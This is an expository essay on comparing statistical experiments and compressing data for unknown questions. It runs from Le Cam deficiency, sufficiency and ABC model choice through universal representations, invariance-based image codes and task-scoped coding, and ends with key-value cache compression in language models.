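Experiment A fails Blackwell's test because of a bet worth a third of a penny on the dollar. Lucien Le Cam replaced the yes-or-no test with a number, the deficiency of A relative to B:

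δ(A,B) = min over K of max over θ of TV(K(A_θ), B_θ).

K is any random procedure that turns A's outcomes into imitations of B's. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The deficiency is therefore the largest error, over all states, of the best imitation. If it is zero, B is a garbling of A.

*Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) explains what δ(A,B) means for decisions. If δ(A,B) is below ε and losses lie between 0 and 1, then for every decision rule based on B, there is a rule based on A whose expected loss is at most ε higher in every state. The converse also holds, so no number smaller than δ(A,B) could give the same guarantee.

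In Blackwell's example, the best imitation of B reports success 48.75% of the time after a failure in A and 51.75% of the time after a success. Its success probabilities in the three states are 0.4875, 0.5025 and 0.5175, each within 0.0025 of B's, so δ(A,B) = 0.0025. The deficiency in the other direction, δ(B,A), is about 0.485, because B provides almost no information about the state. The two experiments are incomparable in Blackwell's order, but A is clearly the better choice for someone with no particular decision in mind.

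For a summary T of data X, the deficiency of T relative to X measures how well a full data set can be simulated from T alone. *On Experiments* (2025) reports that Le Cam's original motive for deficiency was to define approximate sufficiency. Lost information is an average over the possible values of θ, so it can be small even when the summary fails badly for one improbable value, whereas deficiency is determined by the worst value, however improbable.

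This stronger guarantee depends on a number that is hard to calculate. Explicit values are rare, according to Mariucci, and statisticians usually settle for upper bounds. Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, studied the loss from having m observations instead of n. A related measure, which Le Cam called insufficiency, is at most √(2D(n − m)/n), where D measures the dimension of the parameter space. With D = 5, discarding ten of 10,000 observations gives an insufficiency of at most 0.1. If the parameter space is infinite-dimensional, though, the deficiency from missing a single observation may not approach zero as the number of other observations grows.

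### Which models have short summaries

The count of heads remains a single number however many flips there are. Few models allow this. The ones that do are mostly exponential families, whose distributions have the form

p(x|θ) = h(x) · exp(η(θ)·t(x) − A(θ)),

where t(x) is a list of d numbers and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponents add for independent observations, so by the factorization theorem the d totals Σt(xᵢ) are sufficient for any sample size. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) lists the Bernoulli, binomial, Poisson and normal distributions among the examples. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the totals are the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares.

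Conversely, the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem shows that, under certain conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as the sample grows. For other models, as *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) explains, the dimension of any sufficient statistic increases with the sample size. An example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If its centre is unknown, the minimal sufficient statistic is the entire list of observations in sorted order, so a statistician can safely discard only the order in which they arrived.

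The theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from the same distribution and that the range of possible values not depend on θ. If X is uniform between 0 and θ, the largest observation is sufficient at every sample size, although these distributions are not an exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys's statement of the theorem omits the condition on the range and is false without it.

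The statistic must also be reasonably smooth. *Sampling From A Manifold* (2012) requires it to be locally Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the data changes the statistic by at most a proportionate amount. Without this condition, a statistician could interleave the decimal digits of a thousand observations into one number and recover them all later. The theorem needs the condition because it measures the size of a statistic by how many real numbers it contains, rather than how many bits. Even the count of heads in n flips takes about log₂ n bits, which grows with n.

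### Evidence that the coin is sticky

Blackwell's theorem covers every decision and every loss, but it assumes that the only unknown is the value of θ. For the coin, each value of θ describes a sequence of independent flips. No value describes a coin that tends to repeat its last result, so the theorem does not guarantee that the count of heads will help detect one.

The sequences HHHHTTTT and HTHTHTHT both have four heads in eight flips, but the first has two runs (unbroken stretches of the same result) and the second has eight. If the flips are independent, all 70 orderings of four heads and four tails are equally likely, and only two of them, about 3%, have as few as two runs. The first sequence therefore suggests that the coin tends to repeat its last result, but someone given only the count of heads would not have this evidence.

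The number of heads can even support the opposite conclusion from the full sequence. Suppose a coin is either fair, with independent flips, or sticky, with a fair first flip and later flips that repeat the previous result 80% of the time. The sequence HHHHTTTT is 6.7 times as probable for the sticky coin, while HTHTHTHT is about 610 times as probable for the fair one. But the sticky coin tends to produce lopsided counts, so it gives exactly four heads in eight flips only 13% of the time, compared with 27% for the fair coin. Someone who sees only the count will therefore favour the fair coin by about two to one in both cases.

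Fisher treated the choice of a family of distributions, which he called specification, as a separate problem from estimation. He left the choice to the practical statistician but wanted a test of whether the chosen family fits the data. The run test does this by using sufficiency. Given the count, the probability of each ordering does not depend on θ, so the tester can calculate the 3% without knowing how biased the coin is. The ordering, which adds nothing to the count for estimating θ, can thus show whether the model is wrong. Blocker and Meng observe that an analyst who receives only a minimal sufficient statistic for a model cannot check that model.

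Recording the first flip and the number of runs along with the count would fix this problem. These three numbers are sufficient for any coin whose next flip depends only on the previous one, but they would still hide a dependence on the last two flips.

### Choosing between models from a shared summary

The same failure can occur when a scientist has listed every model in advance and stored a sufficient statistic for each. In *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011) found it in approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which population geneticists use when the probability of their data is too hard to calculate but the data are easy to simulate. The researcher draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a data set, and keeps the value if summaries of the simulated data are close to those of the real data. To compare two models, the researcher simulates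 from both and counts how often each model's simulations are kept. One study that used this method concluded that the western corn rootworm, a crop pest, had reached Europe from North America at least three separate times.

In Robert and colleagues' simplest example, n independent counts come from either a Poisson or a geometric distribution. Within each model, the total S is sufficient for the unknown parameter, but the way S is divided among the observations has a different distribution in each model. In the Poisson model, S is divided as if each of its units fell at random into one of n boxes, so even divisions are common. In the geometric model, every list of n counts with total S is equally likely.

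The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the first model divided by their probability under the second, each averaged over the prior for its parameter. It splits into two parts:

B(y) = [g₁(y)/g₂(y)] · B(S).

B(S) is the Bayes factor for someone who sees only the total, and g₁ and g₂ are the probabilities that each model gives to the particular list y once its total is fixed. Their ratio is

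g₁(y)/g₂(y) = C(n+S−1, S) · S! / (nˢ · ∏yᵢ!),

where C(n+S−1, S) is the number of lists with that total. ABC with S as its summary estimates B(S), and extra simulations do not help, since they only make the estimate of B(S) more precise.

The table gives three data sets with n = 4 and S = 4. The priors are those used by Robert and colleagues, exponential with mean 1 for the Poisson parameter and uniform for the geometric parameter. Values above 1 favour the Poisson model.

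| Observations | Bayes factor from the full data | Bayes factor from the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Collecting more data does not help either. For observations with a mean of 1, the Bayes factor from the total converges to 4/e, about 1.47, whichever model is true. The full data would show which model is true because they include information about the variance, which the total omits. The variance is 1 for a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and 2 for the corresponding geometric distribution.

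In a second, starker example, two normal models have the same unknown mean, but one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 10. Samples from the two models are easy to tell apart at a glance. The sum is sufficient for the mean in both models, but the Bayes factor computed from it converges to 1 as the sample grows, so it favors neither model.

Didelot and colleagues had proposed storing enough to be sufficient for the choice of model too. In the first example, this means storing the product ∏yᵢ! alongside the total, and in the second, storing the sum of squared deviations as well. Robert and colleagues accept that this works for exponential families but doubt that it helps much in practice, because the models for which scientists resort to ABC seldom have sufficient statistics of fixed size. One realistic exception is the Gibbs random field, a model of interacting neighbours, where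 the sufficient statistics of the competing models are together sufficient for choosing between them.

Robert and colleagues tested how much this matters in genetics by simulating 100 small data sets and comparing ABC with a slower method that approximates the full likelihood. The task was to decide which of two populations a third had split from. With 24 summary statistics, the two methods almost always chose the same scenario. With 15, they reached opposite conclusions for 12% of the data sets. In a harder problem, about whether a population arose from a mixture of two others, they disagreed for 26%. The researchers had deliberately made these data uninformative. When they repeated the harder problem with ten times as many genetic markers and more individuals, every ABC decision was correct. Insufficient summaries can therefore still discriminate between models, but it is impossible to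 tell from the ABC result alone whether they have.

They propose treating ABC model choice as exploratory and measuring its error rate by simulation. The researcher generates data from each scenario, runs the whole procedure, and counts the wrong choices. The error rate was 20% for the first genetic problem. For the second, it was 14.5% under one scenario and 12.5% under the other. Several of the same researchers later proposed choosing the model with random forests, a machine-learning method that *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) cites.

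### Data reduced for an unknown analyst

In Robert and colleagues' examples, the same person picks the summary and makes the decision. Blocker and Meng consider the case where different people do these. A preprocessor has raw, noisy measurements Y of quantities X that interest scientists, such as gene activity or the temperature of a dust cloud. The preprocessor reduces Y to a summary T and discards the rest. Later, an analyst uses T to learn about θ, a parameter that governs X. The preprocessor usually understands the instrument well but does not know which scientific model the analyst will use.

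Astronomers studying star-forming dust clouds had this problem. They estimated each region's temperature and its spectral index, which describes how the dust's emission varies with wavelength, and then correlated the two. Several studies found a negative correlation, contrary to earlier theory. But both estimates came from the same noisy observations, so errors in one could be linked to errors in the other. Kelly and colleagues (2012) modelled the measurements and the physical relationship together, and concluded that the negative correlations were a product of the analysis, although they had looked statistically significant, with narrow confidence intervals.

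Blocker and Meng prove that a preprocessor can safely ignore θ if it keeps a statistic T that is jointly sufficient for X and any unknown settings of the instrument. If the model of the instrument is correct, T is also sufficient for θ under every scientific model. By the factorization theorem, the probability of the measurements Y given X is h(Y) times a function of T and X, and averaging over X under any scientific model does not change h(Y). When several teams preprocess separate data sets, the result also requires measurement errors to be independent across data sets.

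For example, suppose a clinic measures the blood pressure of 100 patients ten times each, with independent normal errors of known size. The 100 patient averages are sufficient for the patients' true pressures, so they can replace the 1,000 readings for any later question about those pressures. If the clinic also assumes that true pressures follow a normal distribution with known variance, the overall average is sufficient for the population mean, and this one number can replace all 1,000 readings for questions about that mean. An analyst who suspects that the patients form two distinct groups can test this with the 100 averages but not with the overall average. Neither summary would reveal that the instrument drifted during the day, because drift violates the assumed model of the instrument.

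Between these extremes, the preprocessor can commit to a range of scientific models. Each team i summarises its data under a working model with its own parameters η, and the summaries are jointly sufficient for θ if the true scientific model is a mixture of the working ones:

p(X|θ) = ∫ ∏ᵢ p̃(Xᵢ|gᵢ(η)) dp(η|θ).

Blocker and Meng call this the distributed separability condition. The working model can be more flexible than the final one. For example, a preprocessor who keeps the means and all the covariances of several normal variables gives every analyst who assumes that some covariances are zero what they need, and lets them check that assumption. But a working model that covers more scientific models allows less compression.

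A team can model its own data correctly and still discard information that a later analysis needs. In one example, two teams each hold 2D measurements. If the correlation between the teams' underlying quantities is known, each team can pass on a single sum without losing information about the common mean. If the correlation is unknown, each must also keep D individual measurements, because the analyst has to compare them with the other team's. Neither team could discover this requirement from its own data.

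Discarding information can also improve an estimate. In one case of the Neyman–Scott problem, each of many instruments has its own unknown offset and takes two readings, and an analyst wants to estimate the variance of the errors. The maximum likelihood estimate from all the readings converges to half the true variance, because every new instrument adds another unknown. If the preprocessor passes on only the difference between each pair of readings, the offsets cancel and the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true variance. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which compares the best possible uses of two sources, because real analysts often apply one method to whatever they receive.

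Blocker and Meng advise analysts to help design the preprocessing when they can. Otherwise, they advise the preprocessor to work out which scientific models a proposed summary would exclude before deleting anything. Keeping the raw data would avoid the problem, but some projects produce more than they can store. When Blocker and Meng wrote, the Advanced Technology Solar Telescope was expected to be one of these, so its operators would have to discard both the raw readings and the first stage of processed data.

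## How large a summary must be to answer a class of questions

A preprocessor who has to discard data before learning the analyst's question often knows what kind of question it will be. For example, a phone might report its position to a server in a few bits, before the server picks a straight boundary line and works out which side of it the phone was on. Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, calculate how many bits such a report needs.

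In their setting, an encoder sees an input X from a known distribution and stores b bits. Someone then picks a yes-or-no question f from a class 𝓕 that everyone knew in advance. A decoder receives the b bits and the question, and guesses f(X). The encoder and decoder form a universal representation with error ε if

Pr[guess ≠ f(X)] ≤ ε for every f in 𝓕.

The limit applies to each question separately, so good answers to easy questions cannot make up for bad answers to a hard one.

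An encoder with b bits sorts the inputs into at most 2ᵇ cells, each with its own codeword. For a yes-or-no question, the decoder's best guess is the more probable answer in the cell, so its error is the total probability, across all cells, of the inputs with the less probable answer. The problem is therefore to find the smallest number of cells such that, for every question in the class, nearly all inputs in a cell share the same answer.

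### Questions that vary independently

A class can contain infinitely many questions and still need very little storage. Suppose X is a number, and the questions all have the form "is X at most a?". Divide the line into eight intervals of equal probability and store which one contains X, which takes three bits. The decoder can err only when X is in the same interval as a, which has probability 1/8. By choosing the more likely answer in that case, it errs at most half the time, so the overall error is at most 1/16. Each further bit halves the probability of each interval, which also halves the worst-case error.

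The storage needed depends on how independently the answers can vary. The dual VC dimension of a class, d\*, is the size of the largest set of its questions for which every combination of answers occurs for some input. For the earlier three-bit object, the questions about colour, shape and size have all eight combinations of answers. The questions about colour, shape and whether the two match don't have all eight, because a red round object always matches. Two threshold questions about a number never have all four combinations, since no number is, for example, both at most 0.3 and above 0.6.

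| Input | Questions | d\* |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Is it at most a? | 1 |
| A point in the plane | Is it on this side of the line? | 2 |
| n bits | What is bit i? | n |
| n bits | Is the number of ones among these positions odd? | n |
| One of M objects | Every yes-or-no question | log₂ M, rounded down |
| W features, at most k of them active | Is feature i active? | k |

For the plane, d\* is 2 because three lines cut it into at most seven regions, one fewer than the eight possible combinations of sides. In the last row, d\* does not depend on W, so a dictionary of a million features can have a small dual VC dimension. But this requires a firm limit on how many features are active at once. If the features are rare but switch on independently, every combination is possible and d\* equals W.

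The ordinary VC dimension, d, reverses the roles that questions and inputs play in d\*. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every combination of answers is given by some question in the class. It can be much larger than d\*. For the class of all yes-or-no questions about 1,024 objects, d is 1,024 and d\* is 10.

### Choosing which answers to store

Hu and colleagues prove that, for every distribution of inputs and every ε up to 1/4, a universal representation needs at most

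4 d\* log₂(1/ε) bits.

Earlier researchers had obtained a bound of this order for encoders and decoders that share a random seed, but the error was averaged over seeds, so the bound did not guarantee that any single seed would work for every question. For a single fixed code, the best earlier bound was larger by a factor of d.

The new proof constructs the code with a greedy procedure. Starting with no questions selected, the procedure adds a question from the class whenever the answers to those already selected leave it with an error above ε. It stops when no such question remains. To summarise an input, the encoder answers the selected questions and stores the pattern of answers as its position in a list of the patterns that can occur. This list usually contains many fewer patterns than are conceivable, so the code can be far shorter than one bit per selected question.

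To see why the procedure stops, let h₂(p) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is always at least twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. A question that the decoder would still get wrong more than ε of the time therefore adds more than 2ε bits to the entropy of the stored pattern. After t selections, that entropy exceeds 2εt. It also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible patterns, and a result called Sauer's lemma limits this number to (et/d\*)^(d\*) once t is at least d\*. Hence

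2εt < d\* log₂(et/d\*).

The left side grows linearly in t, but the right side grows only logarithmically, so the inequality eventually fails and the procedure must stop before then.

Let ε be 1% in the phone example. Each selected line adds more than 0.02 bits to the pattern's entropy, so 938 lines would bring it above 18.76 bits. But 938 lines cut the plane into at most 440,392 regions, which limits the entropy to 18.75 bits. The procedure therefore selects at most 937 lines, and 19 bits are enough to record the region. These limits hold wherever the phone tends to be, even if the server can choose from infinitely many lines.

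For a finite class, one pass through the questions is enough, because later selections only split cells and never increase the error on a question already examined. For an infinite class, the proof shows that the right questions exist but gives no efficient way to find them.

### Looking up one bit

Suppose X consists of n independent fair bits, and the question will be "What is bit i?" Each additional bit adds a question whose answer is independent of the other answers.

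Suppose a decoder with summary T guesses each bit with an error of at most ε. Anyone who holds T and learns whether the guess about bit i was wrong then knows the bit. The remaining uncertainty about that bit is therefore at most h₂(ε), and the uncertainty about all n bits is at most n·h₂(ε). Since X began with n bits of entropy, the summary must contain at least

(1 − h₂(ε)) n bits.

At an error of 10%, h₂(ε) is 0.47, so the summary needs about 0.53n bits, which is still more than half the storage needed for exact answers. A cruder scheme would keep 80% of the bits and guess the rest. Its error would average 10% over all the questions but would be 50% on questions about the dropped bits, so it is not a universal representation with error 10%.

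The order of events accounts for most of this cost. If X has 1,000 bits and the person with the question speaks first, ten bits can name the position and one more can give the answer, with no errors at all. If the encoder has to go first, it needs more than 531 bits even with the 10% allowance. (A hint that narrows down the question without settling it, as in Katende's setting, can reduce the cost.)

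The same argument works for any class. If d\* questions have answers that vary independently, and each combination of answers is equally likely, every code needs at least (1 − h₂(ε))d\* bits. The upper bound exceeds this by a factor of order log₂(1/ε), which only some classes need. Bit lookup never needs more than n bits, since n bits store the whole input. Thresholds on several numbers need the extra factor. If X is a list of r numbers, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N, and a question asks whether one of them is at most a, then every code with an error of at most 1/(20N) needs at least r log₂ N − 2r bits. For ten numbers from 1 to 1,024, this is 80 of the 100 bits that would store the list exactly.

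### Learning the code from samples

The results so far assume that the distribution of inputs is known, but in practice it usually has to be estimated from samples. Hu and colleagues give two methods for this case, neither of which needs labelled data. The first runs the greedy procedure on the samples. It keeps the code short, but the number of samples that the proof requires grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d\*+1). With d\* = 10 and ε = 10%, that is 10¹¹ samples, ignoring constants. The second method chooses a set of representative questions so that every question in the class agrees with one of them on nearly all the samples. It needs only about (d/ε) log(1/ε) samples, but the bound on the code's length grows by a factor of d.

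Nobody knows whether one method can achieve both a short code and a modest sample size for every class. Even for thresholds on a line, the number of samples must grow as (1/ε) log(1/ε) if the code's length is to be independent of the number of positions on the line. The difficult case spreads the probability evenly over about 1/(2ε) scattered points. Each point has a probability above ε, so a decoder that errs on even one of them violates the guarantee, and the learner has to see nearly all of them.

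### Forecasts that are fair to every group

Universal representations are closely related to a requirement on forecasts called multicalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Multicalibration requires this to hold within each of many groups as well as overall.

Each question f defines a group, which consists of the inputs for which the answer is yes. After the encoder has fixed the summary, someone assigns a yes-or-no label to every input and forecasts each input's label as the average label in its cell. Hu and colleagues find that the worst multicalibration error for the group over all possible labellings, with errors weighted by how often they occur, is always between half the decoder's error on f and all of it. For instance, take a threshold in the middle of one of the eight intervals, and suppose the label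 is yes exactly below it. The forecast for that interval is 50%, although every input in the group has the label yes. The weighted error is 1/32, half of the decoder's 1/16.

A summary that accurately answers every question in the class also supports forecasts that are nearly calibrated for every group in the class, whatever the forecasts are about.

### Networks trained to reconstruct

Neural networks often learn summaries by reconstructing their input, without a list of questions. This does not guarantee a universal representation. If X consists of two independent fair bits, a summary that keeps the second bit is as good for reconstruction as any other one-bit summary but useless for answering a question about the first bit.

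Hu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to test how trained networks compare with the bounds. A sparse autoencoder learns to represent each input with a few active features from a larger dictionary and to reconstruct the input from them. In one experiment, each input was a noisy copy of one of at most 64 fixed points. The questions asked about single bits of the point's label, parities of those bits, or arbitrary sets of points. For each family of questions, random seed and error target (from 20% down to 0.5%), the researchers looked for the smallest code that met the target on validation data.

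They found a code that met the target in 479 of 570 cases, and all 479 codes also met it on test data. The codes typically used one to three bits more than are needed to name the point. Noise doesn't seem to explain the extra bits, because an encoder that picked the nearest point could meet the target without them. Stricter targets rarely added more than two bits, which is expected when a short code can already identify the input exactly.

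In another experiment, the inputs were lists of up to ten numbers and the questions were thresholds. The worst error fell roughly exponentially as the bits per number increased, with a similar pattern for short and long lists. This agrees with the theory, but the dictionaries had at most 32 features, whereas those for language models can have millions.

### Storing what the transformations leave unchanged

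Nobody can specify all the questions that will be asked about photographs, but a designer can declare some inputs interchangeable, as Dubois and colleagues propose. A task Y is invariant if it has the same distribution given any two interchangeable inputs. As before, M(X) labels the set of inputs interchangeable with X. If the tasks ignore rotations about a centre, for example, M(X) is the distance of X from the centre.

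The storage requirement follows from finding the hardest invariant task. Once someone knows M(X), the rest of X says nothing more about any invariant Y. The information that a summary T loses about Y is therefore

I(M(X);Y|T) = H(M(X)|T) − H(M(X)|Y,T),

which is at most H(M(X)|T). Predicting M(X) is itself an invariant task, and it reaches this limit. So a designer who wants to bound the damage to every invariant task only has to consider this one.

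Suppose the designer accepts an increase in log loss of up to δ bits on each task. Then H(M(X)|T) can be at most δ, and

I(X;T) ≥ I(M(X);T) = H(M(X)) − H(M(X)|T) ≥ H(M(X)) − δ.

A summary that stores M(X) but replaces it with a blank a fraction δ/H(M(X)) of the time achieves this limit exactly. The lowest possible rate is therefore

H(M(X)) − δ,

or zero if δ is larger than H(M(X)). Each bit of extra log loss saves one bit of storage. As with the noisy summaries of the information bottleneck, this is a rate per input for long runs of inputs compressed together. The blanks also raise the objection that Kolchinsky and colleagues made to the bottleneck, since a summary can have a small average loss and still be useless for some inputs.

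For 1,000 flips of a fair coin and tasks that ignore the order of the flips, M(X) is the number of heads. Its entropy is about 6 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the full sequence. The count is adequate for these tasks even if the flips are not independent, whereas its statistical sufficiency requires independence. For example, the count is still adequate if each flip tends to repeat the previous one, because the designer has ruled out questions about order, including any test for such repetition.

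### Image codes a thousand times smaller than JPEG

A designer usually cannot compute M(X) for a photograph but can easily make altered copies through augmentations such as cropping, flipping or recolouring. Dubois and colleagues train an encoder on these copies and penalise it for every bit it uses. In one version, a decoder must reconstruct the unaltered image. In the other, called BINCE, the network must pick out from a batch the code that came from the same original as a given copy.

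The choice of augmentations largely determines the size of the code. On handwritten digits, the reconstructing version used 185 bits per image with mild distortions and 79 bits with stronger ones. Treating any two images of the same digit as interchangeable reduced the code to 5.7 bits, not far above the 3.3 bits needed to name the digit. Digit-recognition accuracy rose from 96% to 98% and then to 99% as the code shrank, so it could not be used to measure how much other information the smaller codes had lost.

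On STL10, a collection of small photographs, BINCE's codes were 121 times smaller than PNG files, which store images exactly, and classification was just as accurate. Codes from the reconstructing version were 175 times smaller, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. Images with different labels still had different codes, so the researchers attribute the drop to information that was hard for the classifier to use.

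The researchers achieved their largest savings by starting with CLIP, a network already trained to match 400 million images with their captions. In effect, CLIP treats an image and its caption as interchangeable. The researchers froze CLIP and trained only a compressor for its output, using a separate, much smaller set of images. They then tested the compressor on eight data sets not used to train it, five of which appear here. The accuracy columns compare classifiers that used the compressed code, CLIP's uncompressed output, and the original images.

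| Data set | JPEG, bits per image | Code, bits per image | Ratio | Accuracy from code | From CLIP's output | From original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 1,104 | 76.3% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Cars | 192,000 | 1,470 | 131 | 79.6% | 80.8% | 49.1% |
| Pets | 181,000 | 1,210 | 150 | 89.5% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| PCam (tissue samples) | 96,000 | 1,490 | 64 | 80.9% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
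| CIFAR10 | 10,500 | 1,410 | 7 | 95.2% | 95.3% | 96.7% |

The ratio varies mainly because the JPEG files differ in size, while the code always takes between about 1,200 and 1,500 bits. JPEG also preserves an image's appearance, which classification does not require. Comparing the code with CLIP's own output, which takes 15,200 bits, better isolates the effect of the compressor. Compressing that output about elevenfold lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 3.6 on the tissue samples.

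The researchers also looked for images with different labels but the same code. They found none and concluded that the code retains all the information needed for these tasks. This is weak evidence, because two images would rarely share a code of more than a thousand bits, regardless of what information the code retained.

The best invariance depends on the task. A version of CLIP produced a smaller code than SimCLR, a network of the same design trained on cropped and recoloured copies of images. CLIP's code was much better for recognising car models, with 68% accuracy against 30%, but worse on CIFAR10, with 66% against 79%. The two networks were also trained on different images, so the choice of invariance may not explain the whole difference.

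Dubois and colleagues say their method may fail at image segmentation, the task of deciding which object each pixel belongs to. Two photographs may both match the caption "a dog on a sofa" although the dog is in a different place in each. A code that treats them as interchangeable can't be used to determine which pixels show the dog. Dubois and colleagues suggest keeping one original and using the small codes for duplicates, such as the thousands of copies of ImageNet around the world. This removes the risk but saves storage only on the copies.

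The savings were also smaller on unfamiliar images. For telescope pictures of galaxies, with 37 classification tasks, the code from CLIP took up only about 30% less space than WebP, an ordinary image format, at a similar loss.

### Choosing the invariance and checking the result

Self-supervised learning uses the same kind of altered copies to train networks without labels. *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022) applies the idea of interchangeable inputs to this training and limits the later predictor to a specified family of probes. The representation must then hold its information in a form those probes can use, which the rate formula does not require.

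*A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) shows that, for three common training objectives and a sufficiently flexible network, suitable augmentations can make training recover any representation the designer wants. The augmentations do not have to resemble the original data. A designer who chooses augmentations is therefore also choosing which questions the network will be able to answer, and may do so without specifying them.

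The worst case can be difficult to check on real questions. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) defines the damage from compressing audio as the largest increase in error over a family of questions. But each question in its evaluation data occurs only once, which is too few times to estimate its error rate. The evaluation instead averages the increase within each labelled family of questions and reports the largest average. Because of the averaging, a compressor could pass this test and still ruin the answers to one question.

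### Adding a task to a finite list

A designer may also be able to list a few tasks and how much error each can tolerate. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, study what happens when such a list grows. Many compression systems first reduce an image to features from the early layers of a network and then compress the features. Harell and colleagues had found conditions under which this takes no more bits than compressing the image directly, when the only task is to reproduce the network's own output.

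An additional task can change this. Suppose S is a whole number from 0 to 5, with all six equally likely, and the feature records only whether S is in {0, 1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. The feature is enough to answer "is S at least 2?" perfectly. But "is S at least 3?" requires telling 2 from 3, so a decoder that has only the feature is wrong at least one time in six, however many bits it receives. The feature would be adequate if the additional question were "is S at least 4?" instead, even though storing the answers to the questions about 2 and 4 takes 1.58 bits, compared with 1.46 for those about 2 and 3. A designer therefore cannot tell from the number of tasks or the storage they require whether a feature is adequate.

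Encoding a feature instead of the full input can also increase the number of bits needed, even when the feature preserves the best guess for every task. Suppose a label usually equals a fair bit Z but is flipped 5% of the time in clear cases and 45% of the time in doubtful ones, and both kinds are equally common. The best guess is always Z, which is wrong 25% of the time. If the designer tolerates an error rate of 30%, an encoder that can recognise doubtful cases needs only 0.34 bits per input, because it can misreport Z mostly in those cases, where doing so adds little to the error rate. An encoder that sees only Z cannot recognise them and needs 0.53 bits.

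Suppose a second task has the same tolerance, but its clear and doubtful cases are swapped. Mistakes that are minor for one task are then serious for the other. With both tasks included, both encoders need 0.53 bits, so adding a task can also remove a penalty.

Furutanpey and Bunte also found that adding a task increased the size of the code in experiments with real images. They compressed the features of a network for classifying ImageNet photographs into 30 broad categories, then also required accuracy on 240 finer ones. They allowed accuracy to fall by up to three percentage points on the broad categories and five on the fine ones. The code they selected after training for the broad categories alone lost more accuracy than allowed on both. After they added the fine categories to the training objective, the selected code stayed within both limits but used 35% more bits.

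### What the bounds assume about unlisted questions

A summary built for a class of questions can also help with a question outside the class if some question inside it has similar answers. Hu and colleagues prove that a summary has an error of at most ε on the class exactly when, for every possible label, the best prediction from the summary is wrong at most ε more often than the best predictor in the class. Suppose a factory stores each temperature reading as one of eight equally likely intervals, which takes three bits. If a threshold on temperature predicts an unforeseen fault with 4% error, the fault can be predicted from the stored bits with an error of at most 4% + 6.25%. But if the fault depends on whether the last digit of the reading is odd, no threshold predicts it well and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the distribution of inputs. If all later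 readings fall within one interval, predictions from the stored bits are no better than chance for a threshold in the middle of that interval.

A summary based on invariance can answer a much wider range of unlisted questions. It is sufficient for any new task whose answer doesn't change under the declared transformations, even a task the designer never imagined. If the answer does change, the summary may not be sufficient, and the lost information can be as large as H(X|M(X)), which is everything the invariance allowed the summary to leave out. The assumption can fail even for familiar tasks. For example, a summary that treats all rotations of a digit as equivalent can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

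Meeting a finite list of tasks and tolerances does not limit a code's error on any other task. The code may still work on another task by luck, but good results on the listed tasks are no evidence that it will. In one of Furutanpey and Bunte's tests, a retrained decoder recovered fine categories from a code trained only on broad ones. Furutanpey and Bunte also reconstructed photographs from a late layer of an ImageNet classifier, and the rest of the network gave the same ImageNet answers as before. But classifiers could tell an indigo bunting from a blue grosbeak only 82.5% of the time using the reconstructed photographs, compared with 93.3% using the layer itself, because the chestnut patch on the grosbeak's wing had faded.

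## Compressing a language model's context before the question arrives

A law firm may load a long contract into a language model and then ask dozens of questions about it. The model answers from data it stored while reading the contract. This data can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers compress it. They can compress it separately for each question, keeping what is needed to answer it, or compress it once before any question arrives.

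### What the cache holds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key vector k and a value vector v. To process a later token, the layer computes a query vector q for it and mixes the stored values:

output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d).

Here d is the dimension of the vectors, and the weights αᵢ add up to one. This operation is called attention, and each layer runs several copies of it, called heads. Query vectors are internal to the model, and a single user question produces many of them.

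The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text continues, so the model can store them in a key-value cache. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model fills the cache as it reads the text (prefill), then uses the cache to write each token of the answer in turn (decoding).

The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-14B needs about 33 GB of cache for 120,000 tokens, compared with 28 GB for its parameters. The text would fit in about half a megabyte and is enough to answer any question about it, but a model that has only the text must repeat the prefill. For one document, Shi (2026), in *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*, measured 3.3 seconds of prefill, compared with 39 milliseconds to begin an answer from a compressed cache. Compression is therefore meant to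 keep the cache's speed with less memory. Since the text is already small, the difficulty is keeping its information in a form the model can use without rereading.

### Keeping what the question attends to

SnapKV (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) chooses entries based on the end of the prompt, where the question usually is. In each head, it adds up the attention from the last few dozen tokens to every earlier position. It then smooths these totals over neighbouring positions, so that it keeps a selected token's neighbours too. Without this smoothing, the model might retrieve the country code of a phone number and hallucinate the rest. SnapKV keeps the positions with the highest smoothed totals, along with the last few dozen tokens, and deletes everything else.

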